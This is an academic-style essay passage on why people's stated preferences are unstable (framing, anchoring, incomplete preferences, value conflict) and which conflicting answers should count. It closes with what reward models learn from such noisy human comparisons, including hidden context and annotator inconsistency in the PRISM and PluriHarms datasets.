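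Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, whom Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. They worked in a laboratory, while the original study of products took place in a classroom. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. A starting number probably affects some prices, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be typical. Each fifth of the class in the original study contained only about 11 students.

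If the account is right even some of the time, repeating a question is a poor way to find out whether a preference existed beforehand, because the student will keep giving the same answer about wine. To detect whether people constructed a preference when asked, a researcher has to vary the starting point or the method between people, or between sessions far enough apart for people to forget their earlier answers.

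### When values don't rank the options

Most theories of rational choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them exactly equal. McKenzie and colleagues think this assumption is too strong. It implies, for example, that there is an exact price at which someone stops being willing to buy a hat, when the person may only value it at somewhere between $10 and $20.

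They give an example with two attributes. Suppose a person's values say that one unit of the first attribute is worth between two and three units of the second, and nothing more precise than that. Write $w$ for this weight, so an option that scores $(x, y)$ is worth $wx + y$. Compare (5, 5) with (4, 6):

$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 6) = w - 1$$

This lies between 1 and 2, so (5, 5) is better whatever the exact weight. Now compare (5, 5) with (4, 7.5):

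$$(5w + 5) - (4w + 7.5) = w - 2.5$$

The difference in value between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The person's values don't rank either option above the other or make them equal, so taking (5, 5) under one description and (4, 7.5) under another doesn't go against anything they value.

McKenzie and colleagues deny that a framing effect proves an error because, without completeness, there may be no better option. The usual argument assumes that one of the two options must be better and concludes that a person who picks each in turn has chosen badly at least once. Their argument shows that switching can be permissible, but we still need something like prospect theory or the valence account to explain why most people who switch in the disease problem do so in the same direction.

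Some experiments suggest that preferences can be incomplete, meaning that a person can't rank some options. People sometimes choose to randomise between options, for instance by picking one for some rounds and the other for the rest, but they may do this because they are indifferent or want to hedge. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a method to identify which choices a person with complete preferences could make, even allowing for indifference and hedging. People's choices often fell outside that set, which suggests that they couldn't rank the alternatives. In other experiments, people who could put off a choice generally chose more consistently than people who had to pick something every time, so forcing an answer may itself create some of the instability.

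### The small-improvement test

If two options are exactly equal to a person, any improvement to one should make them prefer it, but if their values don't rank the options, a small improvement may not. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. De Sousa gave a version of it in the 1970s, and Chang developed it in 2002.

In the example above, someone with a weight of exactly 2.5 would value (4, 7.5) and (5, 5) equally and would prefer (4, 7.6) to (5, 5). For someone whose weight is no more precise than "between 2 and 3", the value of (5, 5) minus that of (4, 7.6) ranges from −0.6 to 0.4, so the two remain unranked. The second option definitely wins only when its second score exceeds 8.

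The lung-cancer patient could take the same test. Surgery's five-year survival rate is 12 percentage points higher than radiation's, but the chance of surviving the treatment itself is 10 points higher with radiation. Suppose the patient values a point of five-year survival at somewhere between half a point and one and a half points of surviving treatment. If we ignore the one-year figures, surgery is then anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Raising its five-year rate from 34% to 35% is plainly an improvement, but surgery is still anywhere from 3.5 points worse to 9.5 points better, so the patient still has no ranking.

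Noise in real answers makes this test harder to apply. Suppose the patient picks surgery over radiation half the time and the improved surgery over the ordinary kind 95% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to margins of 0 and 2.94, and margins add up, so the patient should also pick the improved surgery over radiation 95% of the time. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the simple model of two equally good options is wrong, unless comparing surgery with radiation involves about 15 times as much noise as comparing two versions of surgery. It might, since the first comparison takes real weighing, and choices alone can't easily exclude that. Letting the patient decline to choose helps, because an indifferent person has little reason to decline.

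One objection is that the patient may not know which treatment is better. One may be better by the patient's own values, but a small improvement to either won't settle the choice for someone who can't tell which. Chang replies with the example of a person who tastes a coffee and a tea and thinks neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but might still not taste better than the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely here, because it is hard to say what fact about their own enjoyment the person is missing. Chang concluded that the two drinks are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The reply works best for tastes, because people are worse at judging how they will feel about a treatment in five years.

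McKenzie and colleagues draw a related distinction between values that leave two options unranked and values that imply a ranking the person can't work out. More information or an easier presentation should fix only the second problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, everyone chose the better combination once the sums were done for them, so they evidently already had a preference but hadn't worked out which combination satisfied it.

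*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) sets out the exact conditions under which such arguments show that preferences are incomplete. They find that incompleteness need not be a problem for rational choice, and that the arguments may be a bigger problem for complete preferences.

Acting carelessly on incomplete preferences can leave a person worse off, though. Suppose someone can't rank either ordinary surgery or improved surgery against radiation. They might swap the improved surgery for radiation, and later swap radiation for the ordinary surgery. Each swap is permissible, but they end up with something worse than they had. They can avoid this by sticking to their first choice. *Choices without preferences* (2025) defends this kind of consistency as a sensible way to act when preferences are incomplete, and uses it to explain the orderly prices in Ariely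 and colleagues' experiments. If that explanation is right, some people give stable answers because they have no preference and know that wavering can leave them worse off.

### Two strong pulls

Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* traces incomplete preferences to two sources. One is imprecise values, like the weight between 2 and 3. The other is a conflict between values, where a person accepts two ways of judging the options but has no rule for when the two give different results.

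The standard example is Sartre's student in occupied France, who wanted to leave and fight the Nazis but also felt bound to stay with his mother, who depended on him. He might have said "go" in the morning and "stay" at night, but it would be absurd to conclude that he cared little about the choice.

Strong feelings can produce unstable answers. Suppose the student feels a pull of 10 towards leaving and 9.8 towards staying, while another man feels a pull of 0.3 towards tea and 0.1 towards coffee. Each man prefers the first option by a margin of 0.2. Suppose also that each pull varies at random from day to day, with a standard deviation of 10% of its size. The student's margin then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so if asked on two different days, he would give different answers 49% of the time. The tea drinker's margin has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so he would practically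 never change his answer. If the noise grows with the size of the pulls, people will waver most over choices where they feel strongly about both options.

We can test for conflict by taking away one consideration at a time. The student would presumably leave without hesitation if his mother had another son at home, and he would certainly stay if the war ended. Someone who is torn becomes firm once one side is removed, while someone who cares little about either side will still have only a mild preference.

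Bermúdez goes further and argues that a preference can rationally depend on the frame. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he discusses Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks that each description brings out a real reason, and that someone who saw the choice in only one way would understand it less well.

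It is reasonable to want people to look at a hard choice from several sides, but less clear that their preferences should still depend on the description once they have done so. Agamemnon has to choose, and once he has both descriptions in mind, he needs some way to weigh them. If he can't find one, we could equally say that his preference is incomplete. If Sartre's student acted on each frame in turn, setting out and turning back every few days, he would help neither his country nor his mother.

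The argument also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Bermúdez doesn't use it to explain simple framing effects like the disease problem. Saying that 400 people will die hardly introduces a new value when the reader knows that 200 of 600 will live. They still tested the idea by arguing to participants that different descriptions can bring out different but equally reasonable goals. People who had switched answers between the two versions of the disease problem rated doing so as somewhat reasonable, averaging 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.1 for those who hadn't switched. But the argument barely changed anyone's rating, and people may have been defending what they had just done.

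### How unsure people think they are

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their preferences. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people say whether they definitely preferred an option or only thought they did. People compared a bet with a series of certain sums, and their answers showed the range of sums over which each person was unsure. This range tended to be wider for long shots than for safer bets, which left more room for a high stated price.

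Loomes and Pogrebna's results support this up to a point. When the same person valued the long shot four times, the standard deviation of their answers averaged £4.32, compared with £0.88 for the safer bet. But imprecision can't be the full explanation. People said the long shot was worth £18.32 on average, yet they chose a certain £11 over it 85% of the time. For most of them, the stated price must have been far above the range in which their choices wavered.

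Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people to value a gamble and then say how likely it was that its true value to them was close to their answer. The answers of less certain people depended less on the actual odds. They valued gambles with a small chance of winning relatively highly and gambles with a large chance relatively low, as if they were falling back on a middling answer. More complicated gambles increased both the uncertainty and this tendency. An unsure person's answers may therefore be pulled towards the middle as well as scattered, so averaging them won't necessarily recover what the person would say after working the problem out.

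Someone can also be unsure how much they value something but sure of a choice about it. A person who can't say whether a hat is worth $10 or $20 will still buy it for $5 every time. Their uncertainty affects the choice only when the price is between $10 and $20, so it is more useful to ask how sure they are of a particular choice than of the value.

More than one explanation can be right at once. The mother who has to choose which child gets her kidney may be torn between two strong claims, have values that don't rank them, and construct a new answer each time somebody asks. The tests below can at least show whether a small margin between the two options is enough to explain her answers.

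| Diagnosis | Typical pattern of answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | Answers vary at random, and more often the closer the options are | Improve one option slightly; the person should choose it more often, by an amount that fits their other choices |
| No view | Answers are close to chance and predict little about related opinions | Offer "no opinion", then ask related questions |
| Misread question | Answers may be perfectly stable until the wording changes | Ask the person to restate the question, correct any mistake, and ask again |
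| Construction while answering | Answers are consistent within one method or after one starting point, but differ between them | Vary the method or starting point, with enough time between sessions for people to forget |
| Incomplete preference | Answers remain unsettled after a small improvement to either option | Try improvements of several sizes, and let the person decline to choose |
| Conflict between values | Answers follow whichever value came to mind, and both matter greatly to the person | Remove one consideration at a time and see whether the person becomes firm |
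| Uncertainty about one's own values | Answers vary most where the person reports being unsure, and may drift towards the middle | Ask how sure the person is of this choice, then supply information or simplify the problem |

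## Which of a person's conflicting answers should count?

A doctor may know why a patient's answers conflict and still not know which treatment to recommend. The doctor could act only on preferences that stay the same however the treatments are described, look at what people whose answers stay consistent choose, or ask the patient which answer to follow, perhaps after some reflection. Economists and philosophers have developed each of these approaches in detail.

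### Counting only what survives every frame

Economists traditionally use people's choices to judge what is better for them. If a woman picks x when she could have had y, they conclude that x is better for her. This doesn't work if she picks y the next day, because each option would then be better than the other. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a stricter rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. It counts x as better than y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule ranks neither above the other.

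To apply the rule, we need to know which features belong to the options and which to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else will choose for the person. If a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, the colour matters to her just as it would if she had chosen the car herself, so colour is a feature of the car. The wording of a question affects her only when she makes the choice herself, so it belongs to the frame.

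The rule can't be circular, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. If it were, the woman couldn't choose anything when offered all three, because she never chooses a when c is available, b when a is available, or c when b is available. Choosing nothing would contradict the assumption that she picks something from every set of options.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also never ranks an option above the one a person picked from the same set. They proved that no other rule with this property ranks more options than theirs.

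The rule can still leave many options unranked. The lung-cancer patient chose surgery in one frame and radiation in the other, so the rule ranks neither treatment above the other. Or suppose a student in Ariely and colleagues' experiment would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after writing down a low number and up to $56 after writing down a high one. The rule implies that buying the keyboard for $10 would make her better off and buying it for $60 would make her worse off, but it doesn't determine which is true for prices between $16 and $56.

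Adding more frames can only reduce the number of rankings. The "never" standard is also very hard to meet when answers vary by chance. Even in the easy kidney cases, where people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time, a single slip would remove the ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons not to ignore rare exceptions. What counts as rare depends on how many variations of each frame we include, and a rare frame may be the one in which people decide best. For example, someone may understand medical statistics only in a particular kind of chart. These are good reasons not to settle a conflict between frames by majority vote, but they are much weaker when a person gives different answers to the identical question, because no difference between the frames could make the rarer answer the better one.

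Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left for traffic, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. If the lung-cancer patient chose radiation because they thought surgery killed 10% of patients every year, we could discard that answer, and the rule would rank surgery above radiation. If the patient understood both descriptions, the conflict remains.

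### Learning from people who don't waver

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that we usually see each person choose in only one frame, so we can't tell whose choices would stay the same in another frame. They show that we can still learn something about the group.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two frames, and 70% choose A in the frame that favours it while 40% choose A in the other. If the frames push everyone they affect in the same direction, anyone who chooses A in the unfavourable frame would also choose it in the favourable one. So 40% of people would choose A in either frame. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when the frame favours A would choose B in either frame. The remaining 30% would choose A only in the frame that favours it.

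Let $q_1$ be the share choosing A in the frame that favours it and $q_0$ the share choosing A in the other. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer A is

$$\frac{q_0}{q_0 + (1-q_1)} = \frac{0.4}{0.4+0.3} \approx 57\%$$

The people who follow the frame might all prefer A or all prefer B, so the share of the population that prefers A lies between 40% and 70%. Pollsters who average the results from the two versions would get 55%, which amounts to assuming that half of the people who follow the frame prefer A.

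In the lung-cancer experiment, the change of frame raised support for radiation from 18% to 44%. By the same reasoning, 18% would always choose radiation, 56% would always choose surgery and 26% would follow the frame. Most participants therefore preferred surgery, even if everyone who followed the frame preferred radiation. In the disease problem, the share preferring the sure program could be anywhere from 22% to 72%, so we can't tell which program most people preferred.

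The method relies on four assumptions:

- People's preferences don't depend on the frame.
- The frame a person gets is unrelated to what they would choose, as random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The assumption that preferences don't depend on the frame may be wrong if the wording gives people information about the options, as McKenzie and colleagues argue it often does. The assumption that people prefer an option if they choose it in both frames fails if some other bias affects them both times. For example, someone may turn down a pension however it is described because they always put off saving.

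The assumption about direction fails if some people do the opposite of what the frame encourages. Suppose 10% of people do. They choose A in the frame that favours B and B in the frame that favours A, so they are counted among those who always choose A in the first case and among those who always choose B in the second. In truth, 30% would always choose A and 20% would always choose B, so 60% of consistent people would prefer A, not 57%. People who defy the frame always pull the estimate towards one half.

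If we drop this assumption altogether, the share of the population preferring A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck show that most people may choose one option in both frames even though most people prefer the other.

Random flips distort the estimate in the same way. Suppose each person has a usual answer in each frame but gives it only 87% of the time, the rate that would produce Jenke and King's 23% of changed answers. If $t$ is the share of people whose usual answer is A, the share we observe choosing A is

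$$q = 0.87t + 0.13(1-t) = 0.13 + 0.74t$$

Solving this for the two frames gives 77% and 36% instead of 70% and 40%. About 36% of people would then usually choose A in both frames, 23% would usually choose B in both, and 41% would usually choose whichever option the frame favors.

So the uncorrected method underestimates the share of people who are sensitive to the frame (30% instead of 41%) and the share of consistent people who prefer A (57% instead of 61%). It also gives too narrow a range for the whole population. To correct these errors, researchers need to ask some people the same question twice in the same frame.

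### Do people who follow the frame want the same things?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American company's pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. After the company began enrolling people automatically and letting them opt out, 85.9% stayed in. If the four assumptions hold, 63.2% of employees would have made the same decision either way, and 77.7% of these preferred to join.

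The other 36.8% may have wanted something different. Goldin and Reck grouped employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that groups with more consistent employees were keener to join. They estimated that 70.9% of the inconsistent employees preferred to join, assuming these employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race. On that estimate, 75.0% of all employees preferred to join.

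They also made an alternative estimate by assuming that people accept the default when they have too little to gain from choosing for themselves, which gave 56.1% of the inconsistent employees and 69.2% of everyone. In that model, an inconsistent employee has a small margin compared with the effort of choosing. But someone who never opens letters from the pension office may have a large margin and still accept the default. The enrolment figures alone don't show which kind of employee is more common.

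We could learn more by getting some of these people to choose consistently. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how much the frame affects people's answers but doesn't change their preferences. In their invented example, customers decide whether to let a company use their personal data. Under one condition, 40% always agree and 35% always refuse. Under another, where the frame affects them less, 45% always agree and 50% always refuse.

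Another 20% of all customers now choose consistently, and 5 of those 20 points come from people who agree to share their data. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share, compared with 53% of those who were consistent all along. This reasoning works only if the change of conditions helps people act on a preference they already have. If people construct their preferences while answering, more time may give them a different one.

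All these methods estimate how many people prefer each option. We can't use them to determine which of one patient's two answers to follow, although what similar people prefer may be a reasonable guess. Goldin and Reck (2018) add in their *Online Appendix* that a person may think carefully in one frame and go along with the other. One of the two answers then reveals a preference, but we can't tell which one from the choices alone.

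### Asking people which answer they stand by

Bernheim and Rangel argue that if we show the patient both answers and ask which one to follow, the reply is just another choice, made in a frame of its own. If it conflicts with an earlier choice, we need a reason to trust it more. We could ask the patient whether to trust it, but then we would need a reason to trust that answer too, and so on without end.

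This is a good argument against automatically trusting the latest answer. However, a patient who has just compared the survival and mortality figures knows that they describe the same treatments. That is a reason to trust the new answer, whether or not the patient says so.

The main difficulty is that people don't always want to resolve the conflict. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who reread both versions of the disease problem still wanted the sure program in one and the gamble in the other, but also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky didn't report how many people this was. In Frisch's experiments, many of those who switched saw no need for consistency.

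McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people would accept description invariance if they understood the case for it. The people who had rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat" read an argument for giving the same rating and an argument for being influenced by the wording. Only 2% then changed their ratings. They also judged it slightly more reasonable than before to rate the beef differently, with the average rising from 4.7 to 5.4 on an 11-point scale. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the result may depend on how they worded the arguments.

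Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) found people much more willing to correct themselves. Participants first reported which of several rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. One rule is transitivity, under which someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, must also prefer a to c. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit them.

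These results needn't conflict, because the experiments tested different rules. Someone might understandably think "15% fat" hints at something that "85% lean" doesn't, but intransitive choices between lotteries are much harder to excuse in a similar way. Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed people that their choices conflicted with a rule they had already accepted, while McKenzie and colleagues gave their participants arguments from someone else. But a person who has just endorsed a rule may revise a choice simply to avoid looking inconsistent, so a willing correction doesn't prove that the original choice was a mistake.

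### Three tests for mistaken choices

If people's own verdicts can't settle which answer should count, researchers might look for independent signs that a choice went wrong. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently.

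In a typical task, participants chose between a guaranteed sum and a chance of winning $30. The guaranteed sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. People who cared only about the average would have played safe half the time. In fact they played safe about three-quarters of the time. The researchers used each test to check whether this caution was a mistake:

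- The understanding test asked people to fill in the chances and payments for each option, to see whether they had misunderstood the choice.
- The confidence test asked how confident they were in each choice, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- The matching test gave people similar tasks without any risk, where every ticket in a bag paid the same amount but they had to calculate how much. One option was always objectively better, so any caution had to be an error.

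| Test | How often people played safe | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% if they described the options correctly, 67% if they didn't | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution |
| Confidence | 78% if their confidence was at least 50, 43% if it was lower | Taking the gamble is the likelier mistake |
| Matching | 76% in tasks with risk, 64% in tasks without it | The caution itself is a mistake |

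To find out why the tests disagreed, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices people explained, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Only 22% had a top-rated reason that suggested a poor choice, such as not understanding the options. Other people were nearly indifferent or thought there was more than one right way to weigh the options. So low confidence is a poor reason to throw out someone's answer.

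The matching test had a different problem. Many people thought the riskless tasks involved risk. In a later experiment, participants saw a reminder that these tasks were free of risk. They then chose the "safe" option in only 53% of them, close to the 50% we would expect from people who made no errors. They still chose the safe option in 76% of the tasks with real risk, so the same confusion probably didn't cause their caution there.

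The understanding test therefore seems the most trustworthy of the three, though it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks. A doctor who uses it can reasonably set aside an answer if the patient gets the survival figures wrong, but a patient who gets them right may still be making some other kind of mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that someone has the wrong aims. Critics who think people put too little weight on health when buying sugary drinks usually argue that buyers have overlooked or misunderstood the risks. If buyers know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact proves them wrong.

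### What would the person want after full reflection?

Full-information accounts define what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew and fully appreciated everything relevant. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Lewis argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

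In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie wouldn't crave clear fluids himself, but he would want the actual Lonnie to drink them.

On accounts like these, the lung-cancer patient's good depends on what they would want after vividly imagining both treatments and the years that might follow, so neither of their quick answers settles it. Nobody can imagine all this completely, but deliberative polls are a modest attempt at something similar with political opinions. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for guiding advanced AI, would idealise the wishes of humanity as a whole.

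Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the fully informed person may be impossible. To compare lives, this person would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside. If they experienced the lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how the later ones felt. Sobel's example is an Amish life, which may depend on not knowing what other ways of living are like. Someone who remembered a dozen other lives couldn't experience it as an Amish person does. If they instead forgot each life before starting the next, they would somehow have to recall them all at the end without one memory affecting another.

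Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that absorbing so much information would change the person's character. A timid patient who had vividly imagined a thousand operations might become fearless. It isn't obvious why the timid patient should defer to the wishes of someone so different. Railton's version helps a little, because the informed adviser considers what would be good for the timid patient. But the adviser still has to decide how much the patient's fear should count, and may disagree with the patient about that.

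Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) questions whether reflection would lead a person to a single set of values. A person could reflect alone or with friends, read the arguments in different orders, and keep or change various traits. Different ways of reflecting may lead to different values, and the person's present attitudes may not determine which way has authority. Carlsmith suggests that people may at some point have to decide what to value instead of discovering it.

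In the belief-adjustment model, an undecided person who hears two equally strong opposing arguments ends up on the side of whichever came last. If reflection works even partly like this, "what the person would want with full information" may describe two opposite preferences, depending on which argument came last. But the model treats people as fairly passive, and someone who knew about the effect could go back over the arguments in the other order.

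A defender of full-information accounts could count only the preferences that every reasonable route of reflection leads to. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to routes of reflection instead of frames. It gives a firm answer when all the routes lead to the same one, as on whether Lonnie should drink milk, but it may leave the hardest choices unranked.

A more modest approach is to correct only the misunderstandings we can identify. A patient who is wrong about the surgeon's record can simply hear the true record and choose again, without having to imagine a thousand operations.

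### Must there be a consistent chooser underneath?

Many attempts to correct people's choices seem to assume that people have consistent preferences hidden by their errors. Sugden has argued since 2004 that such preferences need not exist. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden developed this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They wrote that economists often picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's wishes before they become choices. Psychology gives us evidence about the shell, but they argued that it doesn't explain how an inner agent would form preferences.

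They imagined a "SuperReasoner", who has an ordinary person's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner may want cake if a cafeteria puts the cake at the front of the counter, and fruit if it puts the fruit there. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cafeteria is doing and hasn't made an error, but the position of the food affects how attractive it seems. A person's choices could therefore still be inconsistent even if they made no mistakes in reasoning.

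This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that one of two conflicting answers must be the real one. It is less of a problem for Bernheim and Rangel, who don't assume that choices reveal hidden aims. In their view, choices can guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". When they call a choice a mistake, they mean that the person misunderstood the options, not that the choice departed from an inner agent's wishes. They also show that if someone chooses consistently within each frame, we can treat the person as a group of selves, one for each frame. In simple cases, their rule ranks one option above another only if all the selves agree.

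Goldin and Reck assume that everyone has a preference, including people who follow the frame. If Sugden is right about those people, the range of 40% to 70% in the example estimates something that doesn't exist. But the 57% still describes the people who choose consistently. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preferences should use only the figure for consistent choosers.

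Full-information accounts don't need an inner agent either, since they are about what a person would come to want, not what they secretly want already. But SuperReasoner would be a counterexample if its choice still depended on where the cake was, even with full information. A defender could reply that SuperReasoner would want a policy for such cases, such as always taking the fruit. That might be true of many people, but their choice of policy might also depend on how the policy was described.

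Sugden instead judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. On this view, a cafeteria should offer both cake and fruit and let people take what they want at the time. A doctor can explain both treatments in both frames and leave the decision to the patient. This respects the patient without requiring a theory of which answer is the real one. It doesn't help if the patient is unconscious and the doctor has only the two earlier answers.

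## What does a reward model learn from unstable answers?

Because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish between sources of instability, what a reward model learns from unstable answers depends on which answers the developer happens to collect. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time in one frame and 20% of the time in another, and the training data don't record the frame. The score difference then depends only on the overall share of choices that went to A:

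| Training data | Share choosing A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| First frame only | 80% | 1.39 |
| Three-quarters first frame, one-quarter second | 65% | 0.62 |
| Half from each frame | 50% | 0 |
| Second frame only | 20% | −1.39 |

This person seems indifferent when half the data comes from each frame, as did the lung-cancer patient whose choices followed the frame. They seem to clearly prefer A when all the data comes from the first frame.

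A score difference of zero makes some sense here, because averaging the log-odds from the two frames, as we did for the oil experiment, also gives a margin of zero. But the reward model will wrongly predict an even chance of A in each frame. It also underestimates the margin of people who lean one way, because their sensitivity to the frame makes their preference look weaker. The person in the earlier example who chose A 95% of the time in one frame and 70% in the other had a margin of about 1.9, but their pooled share of 82.5% gives a score difference of only 1.55.

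### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include an unrecorded frame, the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and random errors of judgment.

If every pair of options comes up equally often, a reward model trained on enough comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average chance that people choose it over each of the other options.

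With only two options, the one people choose more often gets the higher score, but a third option can change this. Suppose a person ranks three replies in the order A, B, C in one frame and B, C, A in another, and 60% of the comparisons use the first frame.

- The person chooses A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- The person chooses B over A 40% of the time and B over C every time, an average of 70%.
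- The person chooses C over A 40% of the time and never chooses C over B, an average of 20%.

The reward model gives B the highest score, even though the person usually chooses A over B. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have scored highest.

Ordinary random variation does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still follows average utility if each option's utility varies around its average independently and with the same well-behaved distribution. A frame can break this condition by making one option more attractive and another less so at the same time.

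Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of users will choose the reply that doesn't mention them, so the reward model will score that reply 1.39 higher. No training method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. The same problem can arise within one person, as it did for the woman who went to the café more often but got more from the bar on average.

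To test the effect of hidden context, they used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply for half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply for the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and another on both halves, without labeling which instruction applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. The annotators may have had clear preferences under each instruction, but the combined model learned a compromise between them.

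Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of possible scores for each reply rather than a single one. With one version, the estimated share of variation in scores due to hidden context was 47% when the model learned from both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data, compared with 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone. With another version, the estimates were 59%, 37% and 47%. The method can therefore detect an increase in hidden context, but the estimated amount depends a lot on the version. Developers also can't use it to determine whether different people disagreed or the same people wavered.

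Poddar et al. (2024) and Chen et al. (2024) developed reward models that adapt to individual people. These models help when the hidden context is who is answering, but not when the same person's answer changes with how the question is framed.

### Are annotators' answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that methods like these assume each annotator has a preference to learn. They think developers should check this first, and they divide annotators' answers into four types:

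- A non-attitude carries no information about what the annotator values, so developers should leave it out or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but may not hold in other contexts.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled.

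They looked for these types in two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked to AI systems and rated the replies on a slider. The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer from an AI system would be.

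Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The 20% is uncertain because an appendix table gives 55% for PRISM, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

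Similar items may also deserve different ratings. Among the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, so people should have rated them differently if one was better.

### Identical replies with different ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the AI system were all the same. The ratings in these cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read each case and decided which type it belonged to:

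| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion received 63 and 85 |

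No obvious preference would explain the three ratings of the greeting. The neutral reply about West could seem balanced or evasive, so the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time.

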